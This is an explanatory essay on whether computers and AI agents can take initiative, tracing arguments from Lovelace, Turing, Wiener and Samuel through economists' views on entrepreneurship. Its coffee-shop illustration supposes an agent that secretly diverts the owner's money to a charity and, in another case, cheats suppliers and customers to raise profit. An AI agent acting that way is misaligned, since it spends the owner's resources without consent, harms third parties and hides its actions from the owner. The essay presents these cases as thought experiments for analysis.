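# Can Computers Take the Initiative? Decision Support, Agents and Self-Started Projects

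## What it means for a computer to take the initiative

Taking the initiative means starting something without being asked. A person does this when they notice that a street has no café and open one, or see a colleague falling behind and offer to help. Whether a computer can do it too is an old question. For most of the history of computing, the standard answer was no, because people decide what is worth doing and computers help them do it. That answer needs another look now that some software runs for days without anyone typing, sends emails, spends money and writes more software.

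Whether computers can take the initiative matters for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning harm on the scale of whole societies or worse. A common reassurance is that machines do only what people tell them. If that is true, the danger lies with whoever gives the orders. Otherwise, even a harmless order from a well-meaning owner might lead to something the owner never intended. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "initiative" can mean either choosing how to reach a goal someone else has set or choosing the goal itself.

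### The computer as helper

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of the helper view. Licklider, an American psychologist, proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. In the older man-machine systems, he wrote, the human operator had "supplied the initiative", and the machinery only extended an arm or an eye. He wanted the machine to do more, especially to help people work out what their problem was, but he described its role in matters such as diagnosis and judging relevance as clearly secondary.

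His case rested partly on a study of his own work. In 1957 he logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that his choice of what to attempt had depended largely on how much clerical work it would take. The division of labour is therefore less clear than it looks, because a helper that makes some projects easier will change which ones its user starts, even if the user does all the choosing.

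Licklider added that people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "at least in the early years". He thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future. Until then, people and computers would work as partners, for perhaps 15 years, or 10, or 500. So he meant his division of labour for a limited period and did not derive it from what a computer is. It fit the computers of 1960 rather well, because a programmer had to foresee every alternative, and when something unforeseen came up, the whole process halted until somebody extended the program.

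Business computing adopted the same view. A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person, who then decides and acts. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) set out an influential version of the idea in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, though they used the term "management decision systems". The present name was in use by 1979, when it was the title of Scott Morton's *Decision Support Systems*. People still disagree about whether AI should stay in an advisory role.

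Gorry and Scott Morton's framework borrows three phases of decision-making from the economist Herbert Simon. "Intelligence", in the military sense, means searching the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. "Design" means working out possible courses of action, and "choice" means selecting one. They call a problem fully structured when someone can write a rule for each phase, as in stock control where demand, delivery times and costs are all predictable. A computer can then find the problem, generate the answer and act on it without a manager. New products and company takeovers are at the other extreme, with no rule for any phase. They thought software could only help with such problems by offering access to data and useful ways of displaying it.

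Starting a business belongs at that far end. But Gorry and Scott Morton thought the line between the two kinds of decision moved over time. Reordering stock had once taken a well-paid middle manager with considerable skill, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They expected more decisions to cross the line as people came to understand them. They still expected managers to have enough work, because for every problem solved, ten more would be waiting.

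### Agents, autonomy and levels of automation

By the 1990s computer scientists were building a different kind of program, which they called an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed the field in *Intelligent agents* and set out a modest definition that many researchers could accept. An agent works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. It communicates with other agents and perhaps with people, and it responds promptly to changes around it. It is also "pro-active", meaning that it not only responds but also shows goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative".

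Initiative is part of a standard definition of an agent, but it's a fairly modest kind of initiative. In one imagined scene, an email arrives to say that a conference has accepted the user's paper. Without prompting, the user's digital assistant searches several databases and presents a summary of the cheapest and most convenient travel options. The user presumably wanted to get to the conference, and still picks the flight. The usual name for this is proactive assistance, meaning help that a program offers or gives before the user asks for it.

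Wooldridge and Jennings also repeat a caution from Yoav Shoham's earlier work about describing machines as having beliefs and goals. Treating a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current is consistent but useless, because we can describe its mechanism more simply. For a complicated program, a description of the mechanism may be far too long to use, and talking about goals is then useful because it helps people predict what the program will do. When an agent "adopts an aim" or "chooses" below, the words are meant in this sense and don't imply consciousness or feeling.

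The modest definition leaves open where the goals come from. The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi is more useful on this point because he separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). He explained the difference again in a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) included in their collection *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*. On his account, autonomy is always from somebody and about something. A delivery drone, for example, might choose its route independently of its operator but be unable to choose the address. A system with "goal autonomy" acts on its own internal motives and does more than execute orders with some leeway about timing and means.

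A computer's motives can be "its own" even if they have outside causes. Otherwise, people would have no motives of their own either. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, lists the places a goal can come from: evolution, a designer, learning, another person's order or need, or reasoning about what would serve a goal the agent already has. In his account, learning can also turn a means into an end. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, require less for autonomy. An agent must have the right kinds of goals and select among them, but it need not create new ones. On their account, even a fully deterministic machine can be autonomous.

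Engineers instead asked how much of a job to hand over to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely steered underwater vehicles and produced a widely used scale of ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy. On such a scale, a machine that lists options for a person is near the bottom, one that acts once a person approves is around the middle, and one that acts and reports afterwards, if at all, is near the top.

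Shneiderman (2020) objects to a single scale for automation and human control because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He uses two separate scales and wants designers to aim high on both. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Both versions measure how much the machine does and how far a person can steer or stop it, but they leave out who thought of the job, which matters for the question of initiative. A thermostat can run all winter without supervision, but it doesn't come up with its own tasks.

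### How a program acts when nobody is typing

An AI agent today usually consists of a language model, which is a program that produces text in reply to text, and ordinary software around it. The model by itself does nothing between requests. The software around it turns single replies into continuing activity.

1. A trigger sets the agent running. It may be a person's message, an event such as an incoming email, or a timer that goes off every hour.
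2. The software puts together the text that the model will read. This includes the owner's standing instructions, notes that earlier runs saved (the agent's "memory"), whatever has just happened, and a list of available tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment account.
3. The model produces text that proposes an action, for example an email to a supplier, complete with address and wording.
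4. The software checks the proposal against the agent's permissions and, in some set-ups, holds it until a person approves. A tool then carries it out.
5. The software stores the result, whether that is a confirmation, an error message or a new bank balance, and adds it to the text.
6. The model reads the longer text and proposes the next action. This repeats until the model proposes nothing further or the run hits a limit on time or spending. The agent may save notes for next time before it stops.

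None of these steps needs a new message from a person, but somebody wrote the standing instructions, perhaps months ago, and somebody switched the system on.

A model started by a timer can still take the initiative, though a timer alone doesn't give a machine initiative, as an alarm clock shows. The timer fixes only when the model runs. It goes off the same way whether the instructions read "check the stock" or "grow this business", but what the model does next may be very different. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sits down every Monday morning to think about what to try next is following a schedule, but still comes up with the ideas.

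Memory complicates the question more than timers do. Suppose an agent ends Monday's run by saving the note "Next: find a cheaper roaster." On Tuesday the software gives the model that note along with the owner's instructions, and the model continues from there. Saved notes let a plan last for weeks even though the model retains nothing between runs, but they also mean that the agent follows some instructions no person wrote. If the agent has a scheduling tool, it can also set the timer for its next run, so the trigger comes from its earlier output too. A person always starts the chain. There is a much older argument about whether this makes everything that follows the execution of an order, and Alan Turing's definition of initiative is part of it.

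What has changed since 1960 is mostly step 3. The programmer Licklider described had to foresee the alternatives, but the person who sets up an agent supplies tools and an instruction, and usually has no list of what the agent might do with them.

### Initiative in means, in projects and in ends

Three different things can go by the name of initiative, and most of the confusion clears up once they have separate names.

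*Initiative in means* is choosing one's own steps and subgoals towards a goal someone else set. A subgoal is an aim that an agent adopts because it serves another aim, as when a program that has to book a flight first looks for the passport number.

*Initiative in projects* means choosing which project to start under a standing instruction (a broad order that stays in force, such as "grow this business").

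*Initiative in ends* is adopting an aim that no person gave, even in broad terms.

The three-part scale and its names are this report's own. The last kind is close to Castelfranchi's goal autonomy, and the first two both fall under his executive autonomy. An agent told to "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" and one told to "grow this business" both have executive autonomy, because a person gave them the goal. The scale separates them because the difference between those two orders is most of what people have in mind when they ask whether a computer could start a company.

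The border between the first category and the middle one is a matter of degree, because a project is formally just a large means. If the order was to grow the business, launching a new product is a step towards growing it. The difference is how much the order leaves the agent to decide. An order to book a flight leaves open a few dozen sensible actions, and the person who gave it would recognise any of them as what they asked for. An order to grow a business leaves open thousands of undertakings that have little in common, and companies pay executives to choose among them. A reasonable rule of thumb is that an undertaking belongs in the middle category if the owner, on hearing of it, would need to have it explained.

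Projects can also be hard to distinguish from ends, because a subgoal can look just like an end from outside. An agent that accumulates cash may have cash as an end, or it may be saving for something its owner ordered. A single observation can't show which. The owner would have to make the cash useless for the ordered goal and see whether the agent keeps accumulating it. Even this test can mislead, since a badly designed agent may continue out of something more like habit.

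### One coffee shop, five programs

A small shop sells 8 bags of coffee a day, and a delivery takes 3 days to arrive. The shop needs 8 × 3 = 24 bags to cover the wait, so its owner sets a fixed rule to order more when stock falls to 24 bags. A careful owner would add a few bags for busy days. A textbook formula gives the order size as √(2DK/h), where D is yearly sales, K is the cost of placing an order and h is the cost of keeping one bag for a year. If the shop sells 2,920 bags a year, K is 10 dollars and h is 4 dollars, the order is about 121 bags, roughly two weeks' supply.

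The rule covers all three of Simon's phases, since it detects the problem, works out a response and carries it out, at any hour. It is highly automated but takes no initiative, because the owner chose the goal, the project and every step.

Two other programs do less than the reordering rule. One prints a sales report each evening, and the owner sees from it that Tuesdays are slow and decides to close early. The other recommends that the shop stock paper filters, because customers who buy beans often ask for them. Both are decision support, since the owner decides and acts. Still, the recommendation gives the owner a new idea, which the reordering rule doesn't do. Contributing ideas and acting are therefore separate abilities, and a program can have either without the other.

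Now the owner installs an agent with the standing instruction "keep the shop profitable", and gives it access to the shop's sales records, mailbox and card payment account. A timer starts it every night. One night it finds that about forty customers buy a bag roughly every two weeks. It drafts a subscription offer, builds a sign-up page, emails the forty customers and arranges the recurring payments. By the end of the week the shop has a subscription service, though nobody had mentioned subscriptions to the agent. The agent has shown initiative in projects, and plenty of initiative in means, but the owner still sets the aim, which is profit.

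The fifth program is the same agent a few months later, when it begins sending part of the shop's takings to a charity that protects wild coffee plants. The donations may be marketing, since customers like a shop with a conscience, in which case they are a subgoal of making a profit. But suppose the agent tells no customer about the donations, the sales records show no benefit, and it keeps paying after a month in which the shop makes a loss. Then the aim of profit doesn't explain the donations. If no other instruction explains them either, and they aren't simply a malfunction, the agent is showing initiative in ends. Its inclination to donate may well have come from the texts that shaped the language model, but no person asked for it.

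The charity example is deliberately mild because the scale sorts actions by where they came from, not by how harmful they are. The fourth program could do more damage than the fifth. It could raise profits by not paying the roaster, or by charging customers for subscriptions they never took out, and still be pursuing the goal the owner gave it.

### Four questions for every case

Real cases are rarely labeled, so it helps to ask of each one what triggered the action, who set the goal, who chose the project, and who supplied the money and the access. The answers for the five programs in the shop are as follows.

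| Program | Trigger | Who set the goal | Who chose the project | Who supplied money and access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales report | Timer at closing time | Owner | Owner | Owner: sales records only |
| Recommendation | Owner opens the program | Owner | Owner, on the program's suggestion | Owner: sales records only |
| Reordering rule | Stock falls to 24 bags | Owner | Owner, when installing the rule | Owner: supplier account |
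| Agent that starts subscriptions | Nightly timer | Owner, in broad terms | Agent | Owner: records, mailbox, card payments |
| Agent that funds the charity | Nightly timer | No person | Agent | Owner, unaware of this use |

The trigger is the easiest of the four to establish and the least informative. A timer starts both the sales report and the charity payments. The main reason to ask about the trigger is that people who describe an agent as acting "by itself" often mean only that no one had typed anything just before.

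The goal is harder to establish. Establishing it requires the whole text that the model read, including the standing instructions and saved notes. An owner's memory of having "just told it to help out" is a poor substitute. The same text usually shows who chose the project. If it includes a hint such as "maybe look at subscriptions some time", the fourth program is much closer to the first.

The owner provides the money and access in every row. Without the card-payment account, the subscription service would have remained a draft, and the program would only have given good advice.

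## The argument that a machine only carries out orders

Someone wrote or installed each of the coffee shop's five programs and switched it on. Many people think this settles the question of initiative. If everything a computer does can be traced to people, then even the agent that started a subscription service was carrying out an order, though a vague one. The argument is older than the electronic computer. It is meant to hold whatever a particular machine does, so it needs checking before the evidence.

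### Lovelace's objection, step by step

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, gave the classic version of this argument in 1843. She had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added notes longer than the article. In the last note she showed how the engine could calculate a series known as the Bernoulli numbers, but warned readers not to expect too much of it. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

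People have since built a general argument against machine initiative on this remark. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer does only what its program makes it do.
2. People write the program.
3. So people have ordered everything that the computer does.
4. Something that does only what others have ordered takes no initiative.
5. So a computer cannot take the initiative.

Lovelace herself did not quite claim that a machine can only carry out orders. The British mathematician Alan Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that her sentence about orders doesn't contain the word "only". He also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark reflected the evidence of her day. Neither man thought it ruled out a later machine that could "think for itself".

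Step 1 is nearly true. Hardware sometimes fails, and a program can include an instruction that amounts to throwing a die, whose result isn't in the program. But randomness doesn't give a machine initiative. Turing recommended it as a way of searching. Suppose a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It can try 51, 52 and so on, or it can pick numbers at random until one works. Both methods lead to 81, but someone else set the problem in both cases.

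Step 2 was true of Babbage's engine and of most software since. It is less true of a machine that learns, because people write the learning procedure, but much of the machine's later behavior depends on its experience.

The main problem is step 3, which can mean two things. It may mean that everything the computer does has a cause in something people wrote. That follows from the first two steps, with some allowance for learning, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because causing something is different from ordering it. A teacher who lends a pupil a book about bees may cause the pupil to become a beekeeper without ordering it. Step 3 may instead mean that somebody asked for each thing the computer does. That would support step 4, but it doesn't follow from the first two steps, because people can write a program without asking for each thing it does, just as someone can write the rules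 of chess without writing out the games.

Even on the second reading, step 4 holds only for initiative in ends, the only kind that is incompatible with doing what one is told. An employee whose boss says "grow this business" is following an order all year, but may show a lot of initiative in deciding how to do it.

### Turing's answers

Turing had already tried to define initiative in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He treated intelligence as discipline plus something else. A machine has complete discipline if it will follow any set of instructions exactly. Turing thought discipline was necessary, since nobody could communicate with the machine otherwise, but not enough for intelligence. He defined initiative as whatever else was needed. This definition is rather thin, because it doesn't describe what initiative consists of. Turing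 knew this, and said that the task was to discover what initiative is in people and then copy it in machines.

He proposed two approaches. The first was to take a fully disciplined computer and graft initiative onto it. People would program it to do all kinds of jobs and let it make more and more of the choices, until its behaviour followed from a fairly small number of general principles. Once the principles were general enough, nobody would need to interfere, and the machine would have "grown up". The second was to start with an unorganised machine, a network of simple units with more or less random connections, and train discipline and initiative into it together. He wanted to see both tried. A present-day AI agent has elements of both, since training shapes a network that starts out as random numbers, and an owner then gives the trained network a general instruction and lets it make the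 choices.

In the same report he answered people who say that a machine's intelligence only reflects its maker's. He compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. Teachers may be pleased that their teaching worked, but they wouldn't claim the results as their own unless they had taught them to the pupil.

In 1950 Turing included "have initiative" in a list of things that people say no machine will ever do. He noted that people rarely offer any support for such claims, and guessed that they generalise from the machines they have seen, which are ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English. His suspicion seems fair, but it also applies to optimists who generalise from only ten years of rapid progress.

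Turing's best-known answer is to a variant of Lovelace's objection, which holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he did his calculations in a hurried, slipshod way. More seriously, he thought that mathematicians and philosophers tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, a programmer would know everything a program was going to do, and ordering the rules would be the same as ordering the results. It isn't true, so step 3 fails on its second reading.

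Surprise is nearly worthless as positive evidence of initiative, though, because it measures how little the observer worked out beforehand. Turing gave an example while answering a different objection. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from the replies what it would do with a number they hadn't tried. Although nobody could predict its replies from outside, the program had no more initiative than the shop's reordering rule.

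Machines' ability to learn is a stronger objection to the argument than their ability to surprise us. Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions in some language. The teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the machine, much as with a human pupil. He found the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "strange in face of this". He also answered the objection that a machine's rules can't change if they already determine how it will respond to everything. He replied that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes more temporary ones, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

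One of Turing's examples shows how a machine could give itself instructions. Suppose it has as an established fact that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now." The machine derives an instruction to do its homework, and it is built so that it then starts. It is still obeying the teacher, though indirectly. But Turing also described instructions about method, such as not using a slower procedure when a quicker one is known, and he expected the machine to produce some of those itself by generalising from experience. No teacher would have given it those instructions, so producing them counts as initiative in means on the scale used here.

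Turing returned to Lovelace's objection with a comparison from nuclear physics. One could say that a machine responds for a while to an idea a person puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below a certain size, a neutron entering from outside likewise sets off a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds a single idea may grow into a whole theory.

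If each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas, and *k* is below 1, the expected total from one starting idea, including the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). That is 2 ideas when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. So a modest increase in the number of new ideas a machine draws from its own output could turn a machine that answers and stops into one that keeps going.

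Turing did not claim that this comparison proved anything, and described it as a recitation "tending to produce belief". It does help separate the question of whether a person started a process from the question of whether the process then grows or dies away. Even a supercritical pile needs a first neutron, so the need for an initial push does not distinguish it from a piano string. But the comparison covers only how many ideas a mind produces and does not address its aims, so a mind could produce ideas endlessly and still use them all to carry out the same order.

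### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In 1960 two people who knew what learning machines could do argued in the journal *Science* about whether a machine only carries out orders. One was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He noticed that people usually infer from this belief that they can always interfere with a machine they have made.

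He rejected both beliefs. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers (draughts) programs could already beat the people who had written them, and opponents reported originality in the programs' tactics and even in how they weighed one strategic consideration against another. His case against the second belief would hold even for a machine with no originality. He granted that people can, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But if a machine works much faster than its owner can follow, that understanding may come too late, long after the job is over.

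An off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know that it is time to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner sets the machinery for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared such an owner with a patient whose muscles are sound but send no information about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over despite having the strength to stand.

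The bottle machine has no goal except the one its owner gave it. Wiener assumed, as Lovelace did, that people supply a machine's purpose, but he still saw a danger. He warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire.

Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist at International Business Machines (IBM) who had written the best-known checkers program, replied that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He repeated the claim Wiener had attacked, that apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. The intentions a machine seems to show, he wrote, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise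 must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This reply to Wiener partly misses his point, since the bottle factory doesn't need a will to ruin its owner. The two men also agreed more than the exchange suggests. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a 1952 essay in which Wiener himself had denied that machines have an independent will and had located the danger in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel approved of that essay and thought that Wiener's later fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He had taken much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man.

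In 1981, Samuel wrote that Wiener had wrongly assumed that tasks that were difficult for computers were impossible for them. This criticism also counts against Samuel's own side.

### What the checkers program could choose

Samuel's reply depends on the phrase "subsidiary intentions", and the program he had in mind is the best guide to how much that phrase covers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described the program in 1959. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and worked backwards, assuming that at each turn it would choose the best move for itself and its opponent would choose the worst for it.

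The program's choice therefore depended on the score, which it calculated by multiplying each feature of the position, such as how many moves each side had available, by a weight and adding the results. In an example with invented numbers, position A rates 3 for mobility and 1 for control of the centre, and position B rates 1 and 3. If the weights are 4 and 2, A scores 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14 and B scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the program heads for A. If the weights are 2 and 4, the scores swap and it heads for B. In effect, the weights set how much each feature is worth pursuing. Samuel described the features with smaller weights as measuring "intermediate goals".

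The program set these weights for itself. After each move, it compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with its new score from looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, so the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation, between −1 and +1, of how well that feature had pointed in the right direction. A new feature's correlation started at 0 and rose by a sixteenth after one correct indication. When a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the sign of the weight and began to avoid a feature it had previously sought.

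Samuel's program also chose which features to consider. Samuel supplied 38, of which 16 were in use at any time and 22 were in reserve. After every move, the weakest active feature received a mark. When a feature had eight marks, it moved to the back of the reserve queue and the feature at the front replaced it.

Samuel trained the program by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring during play, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, and its scoring changed a great deal. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. By the end of those games the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, although Samuel called the learning erratic and none too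 stable. After he made Alpha revise its scoring more cautiously, it won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

Samuel's checkers program could not alter the term that counted having more pieces than its opponent as good. Samuel explained that if he reversed the sign of this term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would keep getting better at it. He wrote that the term was in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

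Making the checkers program give weight to pieces had a second use, which Samuel explained in a footnote. The learning procedure rewarded features whose scores agreed from one move to the next, and a feature that never changes always agrees. Without the requirement to weigh pieces, the program might have settled on counting the squares of the board, which would have made its forecasts perfect but left it playing hopelessly. For this program at least, Samuel had to supply the goal before learning could find a way to reach it.

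He also had to make the program favor quick wins. With two kings against one, nearly every position is winnable, so an early version found a win down every path and had no basis for choosing the shorter ones. He fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay.

The program did less than its admirers sometimes suggest. Samuel had hoped that it might invent features, but he found no satisfactory way to make it do so. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he stressed that he had supplied its knowledge of what experts look for, and that it only had to infer the weights. He thought its success came more from brute speed than from any merit in the method.

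Still, his concession allows a great deal, because the idea of a subsidiary intention doesn't limit how long a chain of aims can be or how far the last aim can be from the first. "Win" leads to "keep more pieces", which leads to "hold the centre", which leads to a particular move, and Samuel had chosen only the first two links. In the coffee shop, "keep the shop profitable" leads to repeat custom, then to a subscription, then to forty emails and a sign-up page. The subscription is a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, and so is not paying the roaster. Some subsidiary aims, such as getting hold of money, help with nearly any order, which is one reason people who study catastrophic risk worry about them.

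Samuel's phrase "following rules specified by the programmer" is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. Nobody wrote a rule that leads from profit to subscriptions. Programmers specified a training procedure, and the model's habits of inference came from that procedure and a vast quantity of text. Samuel's defenders can say that specifying the training is enough, but then his sentence covers whatever the training produces, including an inclination to send the takings to wild coffee plants, and can't be used to predict what the machine will do. If they require more than that, many of the agent's apparent intentions aren't derived in his sense.

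The same point had reached computer hobbyists by the 1970s. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) argued that a thinking program would base its behaviour on its task and on clues from its surroundings about whether it was making progress. It would also diagnose its own failures and change itself accordingly. The passage concluded that it is wrong to assume a programmer can accurately predict what such a program will do.

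### Machines that want nothing

Defenders of the old view now seldom base it on the claim that computers are predictable. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), published in Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepts that a computer can be too complicated to understand. He cites Rice's theorem, which shows, roughly, that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has some interesting property. But he thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions as it reads input, uses memory and writes output, and he says such a device has no wants. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow thinks it is a mistake to treat our failure to understand a machine as evidence that it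 wants something, and he attributes any appearance of pursuing goals to its training.

Fortnow is right about complexity, as Turing's sixteen-figure program shows. His remark about training is less convincing. Training may explain why a machine pursues a goal, but that is an odd reason to deny that it pursues one. His point about simple instructions has a similar weakness, because what is true of each small step need not be true of the whole, just as water is wet though no single molecule of it is. One of his readers commented that following instructions at a low level could look like agency at a higher one, and another asked whether he thought human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. Fortnow would have a good answer if "wants" meant felt desires, since nothing in a machine's behaviour shows that it feels any, but a machine doesn't need to feel desires to start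 a subscription service.

A better defence starts from values. Someone who opens a café can lose their savings, and can also decide after a year that the money isn't worth the hours. An agent told to "keep the shop profitable" has nothing at stake and no obvious standpoint from which to ask whether profit is worth having. On this view, its aim comes from someone else, and it can't really have one of its own. This difference counts heavily against calling the subscription service the agent's own venture, but the agent can still choose the venture. The argument also describes the agents people have usually built. Some programs select their own goals, and whether anything in them counts as a value depends on how they work.

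The most ambitious argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that human intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, a complex system that mathematics can't model well enough for a computer to reproduce. If they are right, no computer will have a will like a person's. But a machine may do a job without doing it the way people do. Samuel could not define some of the concepts that checkers masters seemed to use, and his program beat most people without them. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that checkers is a closed game with fixed rules, whereas social and economic life keeps changing. Samuel would have partly agreed. He listed a definite goal and known rules among the things his method needed, and remarked that many economic problems don't have known rules. This is a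 serious reason to expect machines to be bad at choosing projects, but no reason to think they can't choose them, since people often choose badly too.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt had a stricter standard for initiative than any of these writers. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she argued that to act, in the full sense, is to take an initiative and begin something new. People can do this because each is born a newcomer, and nobody can use the past to predict what a newcomer will do. An action also shows other people who the actor is, and they can respond to it. Arendt knew about electronic computers and regarded them, like other machines, as aids to human labour. On her account, the agent's subscription service isn't an action, because there is nobody for it to reveal.

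A follower of Arendt might add that, in her view, the new always arrives against the statistical odds, while a language model produces likely text. But people often start things that are statistically likely. A subscription for regular customers is a likely idea, and so is a café on a street that has none, yet each may still be a beginning for that shop or street. Arendt's standard is useful for deciding who can make a promise or found a republic. It excludes machines because of what they are, so it can't help an owner predict whether the shop will have a new service by Friday.

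### Where human aims come from

Samuel closed with a challenge that is still unresolved. He wrote that anyone who thinks machines have a will must believe either that magic exists or that people are as mechanical as machines. The usual reply is that nobody chooses the causes of their own aims. A baker's daughter who wants to open a bakery may have got the wish from the smell of the kitchen or from a father who praised her rolls. The wish also depends on her genes and language, which she didn't choose, and those in turn depend on evolution. Turing made a similar point about originality when he asked who can be certain that their original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher had planted.

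This reply establishes that outside causes alone don't make an aim someone else's. Samuel also offers only two options, believing in magic or believing that the will is an illusion. There is a third, which many philosophers accept, that her will could be real and also have causes.

The reply doesn't show that any machine has an aim of its own, just as the fact that birds have weight and fly doesn't show that a brick can fly. It also tends to hide a difference between the two histories. No one designed the baker's daughter to serve a purpose, whereas a company trains a model so that it will do what people ask. If the training works perfectly, the model's only inclination is to follow orders, and Lovelace's description fits it rather well even though nobody wrote out its every step.

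But training may also leave a model with inclinations that nobody intended, which makes it more like the daughter. Her father may have praised the rolls because he hoped for help in the shop on Saturdays. If she opens a rival bakery across the street, it would be strange to say that she is carrying out his intention. Whether a machine is only carrying out orders depends on how its aim relates to what anyone asked for, and that varies from one machine to another.

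### What the argument rules out

The argument that a machine only carries out orders does not rule out initiative in how it carries them out. In 1959, Samuel's program was choosing its own intermediate goals and reversing some of them. Samuel insisted that the program had no will, but he was describing the same facts in different words.

The argument doesn't rule out initiative in projects either. It would do so only if a subsidiary intention could never be large enough to count as a project, and neither Lovelace nor Samuel gives any reason to think that. The argument does establish something about credit and blame. The owner who gave the machine a broad order and a payment account remains answerable for the subscription service, even though the owner may not have thought of it, just as an employer is often answerable for what an enterprising employee does.

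The argument has some force against initiative in ends, but only for certain machines. If people have written down the goal and nothing in the machine can alter it, as with Samuel's piece count, the machine can't adopt an aim that no person gave it unless it malfunctions. We learn this by inspecting the program, and couldn't infer it merely from its being a program. To establish step 3 for a system whose inclinations came from training, somebody would have to check that each aim it pursues traces back to something a person asked for. The argument can't replace that check, but its failure is no reason to think that a trained system has aims of its own.

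## What economists say starting a business requires

If a machine can choose a project while carrying out an order, the coffee shop's agent could presumably choose to start a business, though starting one may take more than that choice. Economists have argued for more than a century about what an entrepreneur does that a manager or a lender doesn't. Their answers differ enough that the same agent could count as an entrepreneur under one and not another.

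### Known odds and no odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make a profit at all. If everyone could foresee the future, he argued, competition would push prices down to costs. Chance alone doesn't change this, as long as people know the odds. A fairly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles burst, so the loss becomes a fixed cost, like labour, and the customer pays for it. Insurers also turn fire losses into a fixed cost, by pooling many buildings.

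Knight used the word "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. The coffee shop would face risk, for example, if it rented a Saturday market stall for 200 dollars a day. After paying for the coffee, the stall brings in 500 dollars on a dry day and 100 on a wet one, and according to long records, 30 per cent of Saturdays are wet. The expected profit is 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 100 − 200 = 180 dollars a day. A single wet Saturday loses 100 dollars, but over 50 Saturdays the shop can expect to make about 9,000 dollars, and even with 20 wet days instead of 15 it would make 7,000. Because the odds are known, a very simple program could decide to take the stall.

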